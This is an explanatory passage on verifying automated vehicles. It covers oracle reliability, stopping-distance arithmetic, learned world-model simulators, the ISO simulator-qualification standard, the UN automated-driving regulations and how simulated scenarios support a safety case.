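Even in a perfect simulator, a flawed oracle can give the wrong verdict. The rover oracles described earlier passed a run in which the rover drove into an exclusion zone, because their formulas listed this as a permitted ending. An oracle can also count a collision against a controller when no controller could have prevented it.

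Missed failures weaken the statistical bounds. After 300 clean runs, the usual 1 percent upper bound on the failure rate rises to 2 percent if the oracle detects only half of all failures, and to 10 percent if it detects one in ten. These figures assume that the oracle misses failures at random. If it always misses one kind of failure, no number of runs will reveal that kind.

An oracle therefore needs testing too. The tester can give it recordings of runs that people have judged to be failures. If the oracle flags all 59 recordings in a random sample, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that it misses at most 5 percent of failures like these.

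False alarms waste engineers' time. Suppose 1 percent of runs are real failures, and the oracle flags all of them plus 5 percent of the good runs. Engineers then have to investigate about 6 runs in 100, only one of which is a real failure. If they keep finding false alarms, they may start to dismiss real failures too.

Whether a collision was avoidable depends on speed, reaction time and braking. A vehicle travelling at speed $v$ that reacts after time $t$ and brakes at rate $a$ needs a distance of

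$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. Suppose a car is driving at 10 metres per second past a parked van when a pedestrian steps out, and it can brake at 8 metres per second squared. With a reaction time of half a second it needs 11.25 metres. A human driver who takes one second to react needs 16.25 metres.

If the pedestrian appears 14 metres ahead and the car hits them, an oracle that forbids all collisions fails the car. An oracle that compares the car with the human driver passes it, because the driver could not have stopped in that distance, even though the car could have. At 10 metres neither could have stopped, so the no-collision oracle would fail the car for a collision that braking could not prevent.

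UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that automated driving must match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver. To turn this into an oracle, someone must choose a reaction time, a braking rate and a starting point for the comparison. A competent driver might have slowed to 6 metres per second before reaching the van. With a one-second reaction time, that driver would stop within 8.25 metres, short of a pedestrian 10 metres away. An oracle that starts its comparison when the pedestrian appears will therefore pass a car that was driving too fast for the situation.

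Zeng and colleagues check that braking can still prevent a collision once the danger is visible. This check has a similar limit, because it would exclude the pedestrian at 10 metres. It prevents unfair tests, but it also removes tests of whether a controller anticipates danger.

### Simulators that learn from video

In a conventional simulator such as CARLA, a car can encounter an elephant only if someone has already built a model of one. A learned simulator, or world model, is a neural network that generates what the sensors would show next, given what the vehicle does. Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model in February. It builds on Genie 3, a general world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce laser-sensor data as well as camera images.

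Engineers can control the simulation in three ways. They can change the car's driving, for example to see whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. They can place other road users and change the road layout or the traffic lights. They can also describe the weather, the time of day or a whole scene in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac, a lion and a pedestrian in a Tyrannosaurus costume.

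Waymo's world model gives testers two things that a flow graph lacks: detailed sensor data, which can expose errors in how the controller recognises objects, and events that Waymo's cars have never recorded. Waymo says that methods which reconstruct a scene from recordings break down when the simulated car goes too far from the original route, because parts of the scene are missing. The world model fills in those parts with its own predictions, which may be wrong.

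The scenarios are harder to enumerate because the model has no list of states and transitions. One prompt, such as "an elephant on the road", may allow many different scenes, with one elephant or three, standing still or charging, by day or in fog. Two prompts may also produce nearly the same situation, so counting prompts doesn't measure how many different situations were tested. A coverage score also needs the total number of different situations the model can produce, which nobody knows, or a list chosen to replace it.

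A tester can keep the list of scenarios by taking them from an automaton and using the world model only to display them. The automaton would supply "person, open", and the tester would place the person and the door with the layout controls. The tester would still have to check that the planned events occurred. A conventional simulator stores every object's exact position. But if a generated object exists only in the images and laser data, another program has to estimate its position from them, and that program may miss the same person the controller misses.

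Realism is also hardest to check for the events that make a world model most useful. Engineers can compare a simulated lane change with thousands of recorded ones, but they have few or no recordings of a robotaxi meeting an elephant. Waymo considers simulations made from real dashcam footage the most realistic, since they start from real events. Quality is also harder to keep stable as a simulation goes on, and Waymo has built a more efficient version of the model for long scenes. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* noted that the announcement contained no benchmark results or independent evaluations. The examples are good evidence that the model can produce unusual scenes, but much weaker evidence that a car that handles those scenes in simulation would handle them on the road.

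### A standard for trustworthy simulators

In November 2026, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 34506:2026, on the qualification of virtual test environments for automated driving. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* describes it as the first international standard of its kind. It provides for qualification at three levels:

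- the performance of the simulation environment;
- the process by which its developers built it;
- the way testers use it.

The third level matters because an accurate simulator can still give misleading results outside the conditions its developers checked. For example, a simulator whose braking matches a real car's on dry asphalt may be badly wrong on ice. Documenting the development process cannot prevent that mistake unless somebody also checks whether the planned tests stay within the simulator's limits.

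The standard concerns the credibility of the simulator, so qualifying under it does not show that the tested vehicle is safe. A well-qualified simulator can still run a poor list of scenarios with a weak oracle. Highways News also quotes Daniel Quirke of Wayve, a driverless-car company that contributed to the standard, who hopes it will expand to cover the latest simulation methods, presumably including world models. The standard's principles are meant to apply to ships and aircraft as well as road vehicles.

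### How the UN rules treat simulation

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved global rules for automated driving systems in June 2026. Manufacturers must support their safety claims with simulation, track tests and road trials. They must also show that their test environments, including virtual ones, are credible. After deployment, they must monitor and report on the vehicles' performance, and each vehicle must store safety-relevant data.

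The rules take two legal forms, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. A notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives the member countries of the underlying agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do so, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. The global technical regulation works differently. As NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains, each signatory starts its own national process and may decide that it cannot adopt the rules. (NHTSA is the American road safety agency.)

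Japan's representative told the forum in March that both drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. A manufacturer therefore cannot satisfy the rules just by running a fixed official set of scenarios. This makes it harder to train a controller just to pass the tests, but leaves more to the judgement of the authority reviewing the evidence.

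Several proposals from the final months of drafting reflect reviewers' concerns about gaps in testing and the limits of simulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS: Approval of the manufacturer's test scenarios* (2026) summarises one that would let an assessor point out situations missing from the manufacturer's tests and ask for more evidence. For example, if a hospital robot's supplier submitted the twelve corridor scenarios, an assessor could ask about a person who turns back. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS: Proposal to explain 8.3.3.1. of the draft UN Regulation* (2026) describes a European Commission proposal that would let an authority run its own confirmatory tests in simulation, within the limits of the simulation tools. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS: Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (2026) contains a third, which would have manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools.

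UN rules already accepted simulation for less automated vehicles. The regulation on systems that assist a driver who remains responsible, available on EUR-Lex, has an annex on judging the credibility of virtual tools. Wider use of virtual testing still raises technical questions. A workshop in May 2026, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing*, listed uncertainties, safety margins and levels of credibility among the points that still needed agreement. These points can affect whether a vehicle passes a test. If a simulator's stopping distances are accurate only to within half a metre, a simulated car that stops 20 centimetres from a pedestrian has not clearly passed.

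### What scenarios contribute to a safety case

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. The argument divides a broad claim into narrower ones until each has evidence that can support it. For the hospital robot, part of it might look like this:

| Claim | What simulated scenarios contribute | What else the claim needs |
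|---|---|---|
| The robot passed in all twelve listed situations in simulation | logs and verdicts from the runs | evidence that the oracle is reliable |
| It fails in at most 1 percent of the scenarios the model allows, in simulation | 300 clean, independent, uniform draws | evidence that the oracle is reliable |
| A simulated pass usually holds in the real corridor | the results to compare | matched runs with the physical robot |
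| The list leaves out nothing common | a list that people can inspect | recordings, incident reports and staff who know the corridor |
| The robot rarely injures anyone | possible causes of injury | records from use |

Safety standards give the listed scenarios a similarly limited role. According to Hodge and colleagues, ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Verification covers the known hazardous scenarios, and a flow graph or an automaton suits this well. Validation covers the unknown hazardous scenarios, for which the standard calls for methods such as randomised simulation. A fuzzer or a world model may help with these. The standard also requires evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

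PAS 8800, a companion specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, requires the use of synthetic edge cases to look for gaps in the training data and the model, and for behaviour that varies between identical runs, but does not prescribe how to generate those cases. SACE, an eight-stage method for assuring autonomous systems, uses scenarios to discover risks, test the limits of the operating conditions and verify behaviour. According to Hodge and colleagues, SACE encourages scenario coverage but gives little guidance on how to achieve it. A manufacturer can therefore follow both and still choose a scenario model that is too coarse.

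Claims about the rate of harm in use are the hardest to support. If human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it does no worse. Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles by February 2026, and billions more in simulation. The simulated miles could contribute to an estimate of the rate only if road data supplied realistic frequencies for the simulated scenarios and physical tests showed how well the simulated outcomes match real ones.

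More frequent kinds of harm take less driving to measure. If human drivers cause one minor injury per million miles, three million miles without one are enough. But these calculations assume that nothing changes, when the fleet's software, its routes and the weather all do. After a major update, the manufacturer needs to justify still counting the earlier miles. Rerunning the old scenarios can help by showing whether the new version behaves differently in them.
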